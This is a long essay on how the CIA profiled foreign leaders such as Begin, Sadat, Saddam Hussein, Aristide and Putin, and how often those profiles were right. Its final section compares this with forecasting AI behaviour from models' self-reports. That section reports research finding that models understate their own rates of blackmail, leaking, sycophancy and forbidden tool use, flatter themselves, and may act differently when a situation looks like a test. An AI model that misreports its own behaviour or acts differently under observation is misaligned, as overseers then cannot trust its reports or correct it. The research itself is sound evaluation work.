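Post thought most leaders' decisions had several causes, and that personality alone did not explain what Sadat or Begin did. He saw little use in arguing over whether a leader's psyche or political circumstances had produced an event. He thought leaders were especially driven to act when their psychological and political needs called for the same action.

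Sadat, for example, had a political reason to seek an agreement as well as a personal wish for greatness. The CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013) describes riots in Cairo in January 1977 after food prices rose suddenly. The next month, American intelligence agencies judged that progress in negotiations would strengthen Sadat's credibility and distract Egyptians from the economy. Begin faced much less pressure at home to reach a deal.

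When both kinds of motive favor the same action, the leader's next move is easier to forecast, but the profile contributes less to the forecast. An analyst who knew only about the riots over bread prices could have predicted that Sadat would want an agreement. The profile was more useful for predicting how he would negotiate, for instance that he would trade away details his advisers wanted to keep, which the analyst could not have inferred from the riots.

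Post thought even his harshest critics would accept that character matters a great deal in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures. Such talks have no fixed procedure for the leaders to follow, and each may misread the other's manner. Camp David also met most of Holsti's conditions, since the situation was new, the possible outcomes were unclear, and isolation gave each leader unusual freedom to decide. The same profile would help much less in routine trade talks, where officials settle most of the text beforehand.

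### After Post

The Center's work for Camp David established its reputation, and profiles became a required part of summit preparations. The CIA later renamed the unit the Political Psychology Center and then the Political Psychology Division. After the Cold War, budget cuts greatly reduced its work. In 1998, India and Pakistan surprised Washington with nuclear tests, and a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that American intelligence had relied too much on technology and too little on human sources and the study of leaders. A few years later, Post wrote that funding for such work was increasing again.

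The most unusual recent addition is a chatbot. In January 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star reprinted the article as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had put the tool into use.

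The chatbot's speed and cost don't show whether its answers are right. The article gives no accuracy figures and describes no tests, and the CIA does not appear to have published any. The public also doesn't know what material the chatbot uses for each leader, or whether anyone has compared its answers with what the leaders later did. The choice of material matters a great deal because a chatbot that relied mainly on speeches would imitate the leader's public voice, which in Saddam's case was misleading about the United States. A chatbot that drew on debriefings would have material closer to what Post's analysts had.

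Fluent answers can also hide gaps in the evidence. In its first study of Begin, the Center wrote that it did not know whether he could compromise. An analyst who asked a virtual Begin that question would probably get a confident reply in character, unless the developers had designed the tool to indicate when the evidence is insufficient. The developers could also test the tool's forecasts against those of human analysts.

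Senior officials still describe foreign leaders in personal terms. On December 5, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe discussed Vladimir Putin at a defense conference in California, according to WGAU's *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026). Ratcliffe had met Putin in Moscow in August and tried to correct any overly hopeful reports Putin might be getting from subordinates, a problem the Center had also seen with Sadat. He called Putin "a patient person" and said he was willing to make Russians bear a burden that perhaps no other leader would accept.

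Ratcliffe concluded from this that Russia was unlikely to end its war against Ukraine that winter, because Putin wanted to see whether the Ukrainians could hold out until spring before he considered diplomacy. These were a political appointee's public remarks, possibly meant for Moscow and Kyiv as well as the audience in the room, and nobody outside the agency knows how far they reflect its written profile of Putin. The forecast has a deadline, so it can be checked, but the war had already lasted through four winters, and a forecaster who knew nothing about Putin's patience would also have predicted that it would last through a fifth.

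## How accurate were the intelligence profiles?

Nobody outside the CIA can say how often its profiles were right, because the agency has never published a list of the profiles' forecasts and their outcomes. The public has a few declassified documents, some leaks, praise from officials who used the profiles, and the recollections of the people who wrote them.

These sources overrepresent successes. Retired analysts prefer to talk about the leaders they understood, and officials thank the CIA after a summit that went well. In the Brookings tribute to Post, a former colleague recalls that his insights were extremely helpful in predicting what leaders would do, but the tribute cites no dated forecast. Leaks tend to overrepresent failures, since people often leak a profile to embarrass somebody, while ordinary profiles stay in the files.

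Guesswork can look like skill when successes are remembered more often than failures. Suppose a unit makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, and 50 are correct. If the public hears about 40 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, it knows of 20 successes and 5 failures, an apparent accuracy of 80 percent.

Researchers could score leadership profiles for accuracy. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* mentions the Good Judgment Project, a large experiment in forecasting world events funded by American intelligence agencies. Its researchers collected probability estimates from thousands of volunteers and scored them against what happened. Nobody has published anything similar for leadership profiles.

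Outside reviews are also rare. The journalist Thomas Omestad published one, "Psychology and the CIA: Leaders on the Couch," in *Foreign Policy* in 1994. In *The Past, Present and Future of Leadership Analysis*, Dekleva mentions another, a 2020 review by Stephen Dyson, who had scored the speeches of Saddam and Putin, and Charles Duelfer, who led the CIA's Iraq Survey Group in 2004.

Analysts occasionally meet the leaders they profile. John Nixon studied Saddam Hussein for years at the CIA and became one of the first people to question him after his capture in December 2003, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2017). Such a meeting can correct an analyst's description of a leader, although a prisoner has reasons to mislead his captors. It can show whether earlier forecasts were accurate only if someone wrote them down.

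### Five profiles and what happened next

The table compares five well-known profiles, listing their predictions, when they were made, the outcomes, and what an analyst could have predicted at the time without using psychology.

| Profile | Forecast | What happened | What an analyst could have said without psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer on Hitler, 1943 | If Germany loses, suicide is the most plausible end. | Hitler killed himself on April 30, 1945. | He has often vowed to do it, and the Allies demand unconditional surrender. |
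| CIA on Begin and Sadat, 1977–78 | Sadat will give up details for a larger goal. Whether Begin can compromise is unknown. | Both signed the Camp David accords on September 17, 1978. | Egypt wants the Sinai back and Israel wants peace with its strongest neighbor, so a trade is possible. |
| Post on Saddam, December 1990 | He will avoid a ruinous war if he has a way out, but is extremely dangerous if cornered. | He stayed in Kuwait until a coalition drove his army out in February 1991, and kept power in Iraq. | The coalition is much stronger, so he has good reason to withdraw. |
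| CIA on Aristide, briefing of October 1993 | If he returns to power, he will "rule with violence." | He returned in October 1994 and handed over power peacefully in February 1996. | He will depend on American troops, who will restrain him. |
| Pentagon-sponsored study of Putin, 2008 | No event, only a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome. | There is nothing to compare. | NATO has just promised Georgia and Ukraine eventual membership, so trouble there is more likely. |

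**Hitler.** Langer's forecast is the best of the five. About two years before Hitler's death, he judged suicide more likely than the other endings he considered, which included death in battle, assassination, insanity, capture and flight to a neutral country. He thought a revolt by the German army was unlikely, but in July 1944 a group of officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power, and nearly succeeded. In *Aristide's File*, even Powers (1993), who thinks intelligence agencies write profiles when they have nothing better to do, calls the suicide forecast dramatically on target.

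It is less clear how much psychology contributed to the forecast. The OSS had asked another Harvard psychologist, Henry Murray, for a separate report, which also listed suicide among several possible endings. According to Mother Jones, Murray noted that Hitler had often vowed to kill himself if his plans failed. Anyone who took those vows seriously could have made the same forecast without a theory of Hitler's unconscious. Joseph Goebbels and Heinrich Himmler also killed themselves within weeks of the defeat, so the situation may explain Hitler's suicide as much as his character does. A correct forecast also doesn't confirm everything else in a profile. The suicide is no evidence for Murray's conclusions that Hitler was impotent and a masochist.

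After Camp David, Carter thanked the CIA and singled out its profiles of Begin and Sadat. He had just spent 13 days at the summit with both men, and said he "wouldn't change a word" of them. This is the strongest testimony any user has given, because Carter had studied the profiles closely and few readers ever spend that long with the subjects.

But Carter was judging descriptions, just after a diplomatic triumph. He had also read them before he met Begin and Sadat at Camp David, which probably made him more likely to notice behavior that matched. People are easily satisfied with descriptions of character. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students identical personality sketches, telling each student that the sketch was personal and based on a test. On average, they rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5. The Camp David profiles were better than Forer's sketches because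 they contrasted the two men. Begin insisted on detail and Sadat hated it, so Carter would have noticed at once if somebody had swapped the names.

The papers were less impressive as forecasts. Their emphasis on Begin's growing rigidity would have led many readers to expect the talks to fail, but he agreed to return the whole Sinai to Egypt and to let Israel's parliament vote on removing the settlements there. One observation in his profile did point toward success. According to Mother Jones, the CIA noted that Begin believed face-to-face meetings between leaders could change how they approached seemingly intractable problems. Post wrote afterwards that the special circumstances of Camp David had temporarily narrowed the differences between Begin and Sadat. If so, circumstances influenced the outcome more than character did.

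Post's profile of Saddam Hussein is public because Post had left the CIA four years before he testified to the House Armed Services Committee. He argued that Saddam was not psychotic and put his own survival first. He expected Saddam not to fight on to "the last flaming bunker" if he could escape, but to stop at nothing if cornered. To predict whether Saddam would leave Kuwait, members of Congress still had to guess whether he would see a way out. Post could have explained a withdrawal by Saddam's wish to survive, and could explain his actual decision to stay by saying that he felt cornered or saw no way to retreat without losing power.

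Post also told the committee that Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction if he thought it expedient. In the war that followed, Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil fields and fired missiles at Israel, but did not use chemical weapons. Because Post's prediction depended on what Saddam thought expedient, it was consistent with either use or non-use. Post's rejection of the "madman" label was more valuable than any of these predictions, because it implied that threats and offers could influence Saddam.

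The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 provided another test, just as Post's handbook came out with a longer profile of Saddam. Herrington (2003), in *The Limited But Real Power of Power Psychology*, gives the profile a mixed verdict. It depicted a man who knew when to retreat, yet Saddam seemed convinced until the end that the United States would not attack without UN approval. Herrington thinks the profile was probably right that Saddam would try to bring everything down with him, and he thinks this prediction led American special forces to secure oil fields and dams before the ground war began.

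If so, the precautions gave Saddam less opportunity to destroy anything, which made the prediction impossible to check. The commanders also had a simpler reason to take them, since Saddam had burned Kuwait's oil in 1991. When American soldiers found him in December 2003, he was hiding in a hole and surrendered without firing a shot. That fits Post's 1990 statement that Saddam had no wish to be a martyr.

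### Aristide's medical history

Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a Catholic priest, won Haiti's first free presidential election in 1990 with about two-thirds of the vote. The army overthrew him in September 1991. Two years later, while the Clinton administration was trying to return him to office, Senator Jesse Helms requested a secret briefing on him. On October 20, 1993, Brian Latell, the national intelligence officer for Latin America, presented the CIA's psychological profile of Aristide to a group of senators. According to The New York Review of Books, much of it was in the news within a day.

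News reports said the CIA had evidence that Aristide had severe mood swings, had been treated for manic depression at a Canadian hospital in 1980, and had been prescribed lithium and the antipsychotic drug Haldol. Helms told the Senate that the CIA had confirmed that Aristide was a psychopath. Aristide denied that he had been in a psychiatric hospital, taken the drugs or visited Canada in 1980. Mother Jones reports that the hospital said he had never been a patient there.

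Much of the case against Aristide came from his enemies. After the coup, Haitian officers reportedly handed American diplomats bottles of medicine they claimed to have found in his bedroom. An article reprinted in Canada-Haiti Information Project's *Shadow plays dirty tricks* traces some of the claims to a publicist for General Raoul Cédras, who led the regime that replaced Aristide. The CIA had also paid key members of that regime for information from the mid-1980s until at least the coup, according to a *New York Times* article that Dennis DeConcini, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, put in the Congressional Record.

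DeConcini (1993) defended the analysts in *Selective Leaks of Classified Information on Haiti*. He called some of their conclusions debatable but said his committee had found no evidence of fabrication or deliberate distortion. He blamed the members of Congress and staff who had leaked only one side of a complicated story. Analysts acting in good faith can still be wrong if their sources have reasons to lie.

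The profile had some basis. Aristide's followers knew that he suffered from depression, and he had made speeches that sounded like calls to violence. But The New York Review of Books adds that one of his worst episodes came in 1988, after attackers with machetes killed members of his congregation in front of him and burned his church. Depression after such an attack is weak evidence of how he would govern.

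Latell's prediction of violent rule was mostly wrong for the rest of that term. Aristide returned under the protection of about 20,000 American troops. Some political killings took place while he was in office, including the unsolved murder of a prominent opponent in March 1995, but they were not comparable to the killings under the military regime. He then handed power to his elected successor, René Préval, in what IPS (1996) described as a peaceful transfer. Aristide became president again in 2001. Armed supporters attacked his opponents during that term, and a rebellion forced him out in 2004. The forecast that reached the press had no deadline, so a defender of the profile could count this as a late success, but a forecast that has more than a decade to come true is of little use to a government deciding what to do this month.

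The CIA did better on Haiti when it forecast what the army would do. In 1993 its analysts correctly predicted that the Haitian military would block Aristide's scheduled return, although the White House and the State Department disagreed. The analysts could predict this without diagnosing anyone, because the officers would lose power if Aristide came back.

### Diagnosing Putin from video

In 2008, researchers on a project called Body Leads examined hours of footage of Vladimir Putin's movements for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military trends. They concluded that Putin had a neurological abnormality, which they identified as Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. Mother Jones quotes their claim that it "affects all of his decisions." When the study became public in 2015, Putin's spokesman called it "stupidity not worthy of comment."

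Clinicians diagnose autism from a person's development since childhood and from behavior in many settings. Footage of a politician at official events covers very little of this, and a stiff walk can have many causes, including an old injury or military training. The researchers could not examine Putin or interview his family, so they had no way to tell which cause explained his walk.

The study would have been a poor basis for a forecast even if the diagnosis had been correct. A condition that affects all of a leader's decisions could explain an invasion or a peace offer equally well after the event. People with autism also differ widely, and their shared traits don't indicate whether a president will send troops into a neighboring country. Russia went to war with Georgia in August of the same year. An analyst trying to anticipate that war would have learned more from the border clashes and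 NATO's recent promise that Georgia would one day become a member.

### Can a profile be useful without predicting anything?

A profile can be useful without containing a forecast. For example, a mediator who reads that a leader resents being corrected in front of his staff can raise every objection in private. The talks may go better as a result, although the leader might have signed the same agreement anyway. Most of the credit Carter gave the CIA was for this kind of help.

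An accurate profile can also be useless for forecasting. The CIA's short film on Begin opened with photographs of Nazi concentration camps while his voice repeated "Never again." The colleague who praised Post for Brookings thought the film extremely insightful, but also called its central point self-evident, since Begin raised the Holocaust in every conversation with American officials. The film may have helped Carter feel the force of something he already knew, but it would not have improved anyone's forecast.

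Popularity with presidents is weak evidence of either quality. According to a historian cited in Mother Jones, John F. Kennedy became hooked on CIA profiles, especially their salacious secrets, after reading about Khrushchev before their 1961 meeting in Vienna. Kennedy told a journalist afterwards that Khrushchev had savaged him. Vienna should count against profiles if the success at Camp David counts in their favor, but neither meeting shows what would have happened without a profile.

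Dekleva argues that a profile's influence is impossible to measure. The best sign that officials value a profile is its inclusion in the president's daily intelligence briefing, but editors there may shorten it, soften it or take parts of it out of context. Some officials also distrust psychology and rely on their own instincts. Usefulness might be easier to test in a simulation. Researchers could ask experienced diplomats to negotiate with actors playing foreign leaders, give profiles to a randomly chosen half of the diplomats, and compare the agreements the two groups reach. This would show whether diplomats negotiate better with an accurate profile, but not whether a profile of the real leader was accurate.

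### Why profiles go wrong

Psychologists have long known that people tend to explain others' behavior by personality and to underestimate the situation. Profilers are especially prone to this error because their job is to describe a person. Post replies that character matters most when psychological and political needs coincide. That is reasonable, but it means analysts must study the political needs just as carefully.

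The case of Volodymyr Zelensky shows how hard it is to judge a leader's character before a real test. Early in the Ukraine war, Dekleva said in an interview for CBS News' *How experts compile psychological profiles of world leaders* that everyone had got Zelensky wrong, including the Americans who offered him a way out of the country. Many people had thought him a lightweight because he had been an actor. Observers had enough material on him, since he had spent years on television in a fairly open society, but he had never faced an invasion before.

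In the same interview, Dekleva attributed Putin's failure to win quickly largely to bad information. Putin's intelligence services had probably told him that Zelensky would flee or give in and that the operation would be over within days. Dekleva therefore still considered him rational and pragmatic. This account avoids blaming everything on character, but it also shows a limit of profiling, because even an analyst who understood Putin perfectly could not have foreseen his choice without knowing what his advisers were telling him.

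Some profiles used descriptions that could fit many people or almost any behavior. Herrington jokes that Hitler, Saddam and Bill Clinton all turn out to have had a lousy childhood and come to see themselves as special. Millions of people with unhappy childhoods never seek power, so the pattern has little predictive value. The CIA's 1961 paper on Khrushchev described him as capable of extraordinary frankness but also expert at calculated bluffing, and warned that it was hard to tell his real anger from his feigned anger. This was probably fair, but nothing he did at the Vienna summit could have contradicted it.

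A forecast can also be vague enough to fit many outcomes. The CIA concluded that President René Barrientos of Bolivia, who felt a strong need to prove himself as a man, would probably "burn himself out before his time." He died soon afterwards when the helicopter he was piloting hit a power line, but a heart attack, a scandal or a coup would have fit the phrase as well. Post mentions the case in a lighthearted footnote.

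Practitioners themselves have criticized uninformative labels. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* compares calling leaders narcissistic to calling bright people smart. In his own later profiles, Dekleva asks how a leader gained power, whom the leader trusts and what the leader has achieved. The answers distinguish leaders much better than a diagnosis does, but they are not forecasts.

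Dekleva responds to the criticism that profiles rest on weak sources by saying that profilers should check for hearsay and ask what each witness stands to gain, as a court psychiatrist would. He says that for every leader he has profiled, he has spoken to senior officials who had met that leader in person. This is a useful check, but those officials saw the leader when he or she was prepared for visitors. In Aristide's case, asking about motives would have been enough to raise doubts, because the officers who supplied the medicine bottles had much to lose if he returned.

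Political pressure may have distorted the CIA's 1950s profile of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh. Omestad cites a retired Marine who saw the profile while working with the agency and said it had "exaggerated Ho's Marxism and underestimated his ardent nationalism," an error that suited Cold War assumptions. The profile is still classified, so this account rests on one man's memory. If he was right, the error mattered because a committed nationalist would fight on long after a loyal follower of Moscow might have accepted a deal.

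Aristide's profile raised the same suspicion. A former senior staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee told the *Los Angeles Times* that some people at the CIA had been unhappy with him, and that liberation theology, the left-wing Catholic movement he belonged to, was unpopular there. An opinion article that DeConcini also put in the record criticized the agency for describing Cédras, whose regime was killing its opponents, as one of Haiti's most promising leaders. DeConcini replied that the analysts had told the Clinton administration what it did not want to hear, as an intelligence service should. He feared that further leaks would lead them to feed senators "a spoonful of mush." His point shows that the White House had not dictated the profile, but the analysts' own political preferences could still have distorted it.

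Omestad concluded that the Aristide affair had damaged the CIA's reputation for profiling, but he did not recommend giving up the practice. He wrote that if policymakers were going to keep asking for profiles, they should demand that the CIA "do them right."

Powers charges more broadly that the CIA has found every troublesome foreign leader about as unstable as Aristide. The published excerpts only partly support him. In 1961 the agency described Fidel Castro as highly neurotic but not "crazy," and in the 1980s it diagnosed Libya's Muammar Qaddafi with a severe personality disorder but said he was not psychotic. It also judged Castro "quite vulnerable to certain kinds of psychological pressure." Castro stayed in power for more than four decades after that, despite an American embargo and repeated attempts to kill him.

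### The dispute over remote diagnosis

In 1964 an American magazine asked thousands of psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. More than a thousand of those who replied said he was not, and some offered diagnoses. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule, which bars psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The association reaffirmed the rule in March 2017, after many publications about Donald Trump's mental health.

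Supporters of the rule argue that a diagnosis from a distance is unreliable and makes the profession look partisan. The psychiatrist Allen Frances also objects that most such diagnoses would be invalid even if an examination were possible, because a mental disorder normally has to cause distress or interfere with the person's life, and someone who has risen to rule a country usually shows neither. Dekleva also doubts that leadership profiles would meet the standard that American federal courts set for expert scientific testimony.

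Profilers answer that the rule suits press commentary better than government work. A president who must negotiate with a hostile leader will form an opinion of that leader anyway, and a trained psychiatrist can at least correct the worst mistakes. Dekleva fears that the rule will discourage younger psychiatrists from entering the field. He wants the association to revise it into a set of guidelines, with standards of training and peer review like those of forensic psychiatry. Even a strict reading of the rule would allow most of a good profile, because an analyst can report that Begin argues over wording without diagnosing him.

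The debate has paid more attention to the risks for psychiatrists than to the risks for the people they describe. An article on StrikeSource (2020) lists embarrassment, lawsuits, complaints to licensing boards, online harassment and even death threats, nearly all of them risks to the author. It also warns that classified profiles can leak. When Aristide's profile leaked, it gave American politicians a reason to oppose the elected president's return, based on a hospital stay that the hospital said had never happened. He could not see the evidence or question the witnesses, and the subject of a secret profile cannot correct a mistake before officials act on it.

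## Does a self-description or an outside profile predict what an AI system does?

Developers can test an AI model in only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use it. The tests they most need are often the most expensive, such as those in which a model uses software tools for a long time or interacts with several people at once. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) note in *Strangers to Themselves* that developers may therefore want to rely on a model's stated values or its predictions of what it would do. Langer and Post faced much the same problem when they profiled foreign leaders.

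An AI model is in several ways easier to study than a foreign leader. Researchers can give a model the same questionnaire 30 times, which a foreign leader would not agree to answer at all. They can put a model in the same crisis repeatedly, changing one detail, and count how often the outcome changes. They have a complete record and don't depend on witnesses. They can also compare how many models act in the same situation, while Greenstein could only ask historians to imagine such a comparison between leaders.

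In some ways, AI systems are harder to profile than foreign leaders. Developers train models on text that includes personality tests and descriptions of how AI assistants behave, so a model can produce a plausible self-description that has little to do with how it acts. Some models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Developers also replace their models often, and a record of one version's behavior may not hold for the next.

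### Personality questionnaires

Most research on the personality of AI models uses the Big Five, a standard set of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models trained to follow instructions a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, saw a user's contrary opinion, and answered again. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

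About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Only 52 percent of those ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The one exception was Qwen3 235B, a large Chinese model, at 82 percent. Links in an unexpected direction could still help a forecaster if they were the same for every model, but the directions varied across traits, tasks and model families. When Han and colleagues instructed the models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy hardly changed.

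Card games are very different from what most people use chatbots for, so Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, studied replies to everyday questions. They used 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, which linked the replies to the values and traits of the people who identified with them. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each of eight models was to produce each reply. If a model gave high probabilities to replies favored by people who value kindness, kindness ranked high in its profile.

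When AI systems answered two questionnaires on the same values or traits, the resulting rankings were similar, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. The correlations between a questionnaire and the profile drawn from everyday replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. For people, however, the same questionnaires helped predict which replies they would identify with.

The correlations may be low because the questionnaires misdescribed the models' dispositions, or because the models had no such dispositions to describe. Song and colleagues found that a model's probabilities for replies linked to the same value were about as scattered as those for replies grouped at random, so the everyday replies showed no consistent profile for a questionnaire to match. Because the researchers chose the replies in advance, their method may miss tendencies that appear when a model writes freely.

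The questionnaires may agree with one another because it is obvious what they measure. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a particular trait or value, the models did well on questionnaire items and very badly on the everyday replies. They then reworded the questionnaire items, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item measured accounted for 49 percent of the variation in a model's answers to the original Big Five questionnaire, and 24 percent after the rewording. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain, from 53 to 43 percent.

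A consistent set of answers is weak evidence of a consistent character. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears when the test items, framings and tasks change.

### Were the traits too human?

Human questionnaires might fail because a word like "extraversion" doesn't describe anything that varies among AI models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about known behaviors of AI models, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times. Their answers fell into five stable groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness,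 boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then gave each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them for the same five qualities, and three language models rated the full set. The human and AI ratings agreed moderately (r = 0.51), so the models differed in ways that observers could see.

The models' self-reports hardly predicted these differences. Their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09. At that level, if one model describes itself as more cautious than another, people will also rate it as more cautious only about 53 percent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded than average. Self-reported verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with only 25 models even this could be chance. It also barely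 correlated with the number of words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

Contreras's correlation of 0.09 is the easiest in this research to compare with those for human traits, because it is based on differences between models, just as psychologists' correlations are based on differences between people. It is lower than Mischel's ceiling of about 0.3 for single acts, even though each model's human score was an average of many ratings (a median of 37). The evidence is limited to 20 requests, and several of the 25 models came from the same developers and probably resemble one another.

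Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who checked the self-reports only against AI graders would have thought they were fairly accurate.

### Asking about one specific behavior

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so the questions may have been too general. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict their behavior better, with a typical correlation of 0.47, compared with about 0.20 for broad traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* and applied the idea to 11 models. They asked, for instance, whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

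The researchers ran each model in about 54 settings, varying its standing instructions, the randomness of its output and the version of the questionnaire. They then checked whether each model acted accordingly in the settings where it reported a stronger intention. The table gives the average correlations, first with the questions and the task in the same conversation and then with them in separate ones. The last column shows whether a model behaved the same way in a given setting under both arrangements.

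| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, answers to specific questions predicted behavior far better than broad traits did. Their correlation with behavior averaged 0.40 over the first three tasks, while the best Big Five trait for each of these tasks reached 0.06 or 0.07.

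But much of this success probably came from the questions themselves. Each task's questionnaire had two versions describing opposite policies. For sycophancy, one described judging independently and the other described deferring when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whichever policy the questions described, without being told to. In a separate conversation, the questions were no longer in the model's context. Its self-reports stayed fairly similar, but its sycophantic behavior changed completely, and the correlation disappeared.

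The results from separate conversations matter more to a developer, because a model in use will rarely have just answered a questionnaire about what it is about to do. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link across conversations. Qwen3 235B, which had looked most consistent in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The negative correlations for stereotyping mean that models produced more stereotyped associations in the settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Taking these self-reports at face value would mislead a forecaster, but because the link held across conversations, the forecaster could predict the opposite of what the reports suggest. The link was very strong in two Claude models but weak or absent in several others, so the forecaster would first have to measure it in the model concerned.

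### Fifteen ways to forecast a model

Even an accurate self-report may contain nothing specific to the model that gave it. If nearly all models give way when a user insists, a model that predicts it will give way could be describing AI assistants in general. According to Blandfort and Pawar, earlier studies did not compare self-reports with forecasts made without consulting the model in question. They made such forecasts by averaging the measured behavior of other models. This average, the cross-model mean, works like a base rate for a particular situation.

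Their study tested nine models on nine evaluations. Three of the models took part twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 12 entries. Each evaluation is divided into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and a user then insists on a different answer. The conditions are school and university subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model gave in on each one. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject. The average behavior of the other models ranked the subjects much better, with a correlation of 0.37.

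Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 forecasting methods, choosing each method's settings on one part of the data and scoring its forecasts on another. The "outside analyst" was a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, which received the measured record of the model it was profiling.

| Information used | Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, on its own behavior (self-report) | 0.04 |
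| Description of the situation | The model, on which of two values it would put first | 0.09 |
| Description of the situation | Average of other models' self-reports | 0.10 |
| Description of the situation | The model, on AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of two situations | The model, on which would more likely lead it to act | 0.22 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
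| The model's record in other conditions | Outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The same record as one block of text | Outside analyst | 0.30 |
| The exact test questions | The model, on its own behavior | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, in pairs | The model, on which would more likely lead it to act | 0.22 |
| The exact test questions | The model, on AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
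| Invented practice scenarios | The model's measured behavior in them | 0.14 |
| Practice scenarios based on the test questions | The model's measured behavior in them | 0.11 |
| Other models' behavior in the same conditions | Their average (cross-model mean) | 0.53 |

If the numbers follow a bell curve, a forecast with a correlation of 0.04 will correctly identify which of two conditions has more of the behavior about 51 percent of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.53 will do so about 68 percent of the time.

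More information improved the self-reports, but models given the exact test questions predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The outside analyst made better use of a model's record than the model did. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with the behavior of every model in the study. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, so the self-descriptions fit other models almost as well as the models that gave them.

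Larger and more recent models did not describe themselves detectably better, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Training helped only with narrow tasks. After training on its own responses, Llama 3.3 70B could predict a feature of its next reply, such as the second word, 74 percent of the time, up from 46 percent. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior in the evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training a model on its measured rates of behavior also changed that behavior, so the model then partly described how it had behaved before the training.

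Practice scenarios, which no profiler can arrange for a foreign leader, took a lot of resources and were usually disappointing. They worked best in the most alarming evaluation, in which models can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, with a correlation of 0.56, higher than for any other method. Basing the scenarios on the exact test material lowered the correlation to 0.27. These scenarios looked like the original tests but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

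### A flattering bias

The models' self-reports also underestimated their measured rates of misbehavior, by an average of 19 percentage points across all nine evaluations. The gap was 42 points in PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will use a tool it has been told not to use.

Some of this could be general optimism about AI, so Blandfort and Pawar compared each self-report with the same model's answer about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly harmful, predictions about "you" were 15 points lower than predictions about AI agents in general. With the exact test questions, the difference was 9 points. When the question was how many answers the model would get right, asking about "you" raised the prediction. The bias therefore favors the model in both cases.

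More explicit questions can make a model's self-predictions worse. In one evaluation, models could earn extra points by choosing an answer they had reason to think was wrong. When researchers asked a small Gemini model about this in general terms, it predicted on average that it would do so 75 percent of the time. When they spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

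A developer can't correct for the bias by adding 15 points to every self-report, because the difference ranged from 6 to 32 points across the harmful behaviors. Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the bias but doesn't make the predicted rates more accurate. When based only on a description of the situation, these general predictions missed the true rate by an average of 27 points, compared with 25 for the self-reports. They were less biased because they were too high more often, so their overestimates offset more of their underestimates.

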